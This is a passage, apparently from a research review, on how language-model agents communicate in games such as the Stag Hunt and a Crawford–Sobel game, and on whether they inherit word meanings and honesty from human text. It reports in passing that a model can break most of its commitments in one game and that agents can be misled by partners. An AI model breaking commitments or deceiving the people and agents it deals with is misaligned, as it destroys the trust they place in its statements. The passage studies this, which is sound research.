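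The most convincing of the other explanations is that language models inherit the meanings of words from human language. Two learners gain almost nothing from a new code until both have changed their behavior, but a language model's first message can already be useful. Madmoun and Lahlou found that letting each agent send a single word raised cooperation in a Stag Hunt from 0% to 48.3%. Words can also work between different models. When interests conflicted most, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% efficiency together, more than either did with a copy of itself, whereas agents with learned codes often fail with partners they have not met. The direct test would be to repeat the resource game with the same models and meaningless symbols, but nobody appears to have done this. The closest available comparison, with irrelevant text, showed a clear effect of content in only some models.

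The idea that models inherit honesty from human writing has less support. People in experiments tend to reveal more than theory predicts, and models trained on human writing might do the same. But the same model can keep all its commitments in one game and break most of them in another, and telling models to be honest hardly changed their reports in the Crawford–Sobel game.

Training to be helpful might make agents more forthcoming or more willing to agree. Sonnet accepted 44% of its partners' explicit proposals, compared with 21% for GPT-5 mini. Hasani Balyani and colleagues expected such training to produce extra truthfulness, but all eight of their models had received it. Separating its effect from that of human text would require comparing the same model before and after the training, which none of these studies did.

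In the games with conflicting interests, the models' internal settings also stayed fixed. A misled agent could become more cautious while it remembered what had happened, but it could not lose its understanding of the words or its general tendency to listen. Training each agent further on its own reward would make these losses possible, and would test whether an inherited language survives the incentives that can stop a new one from forming.
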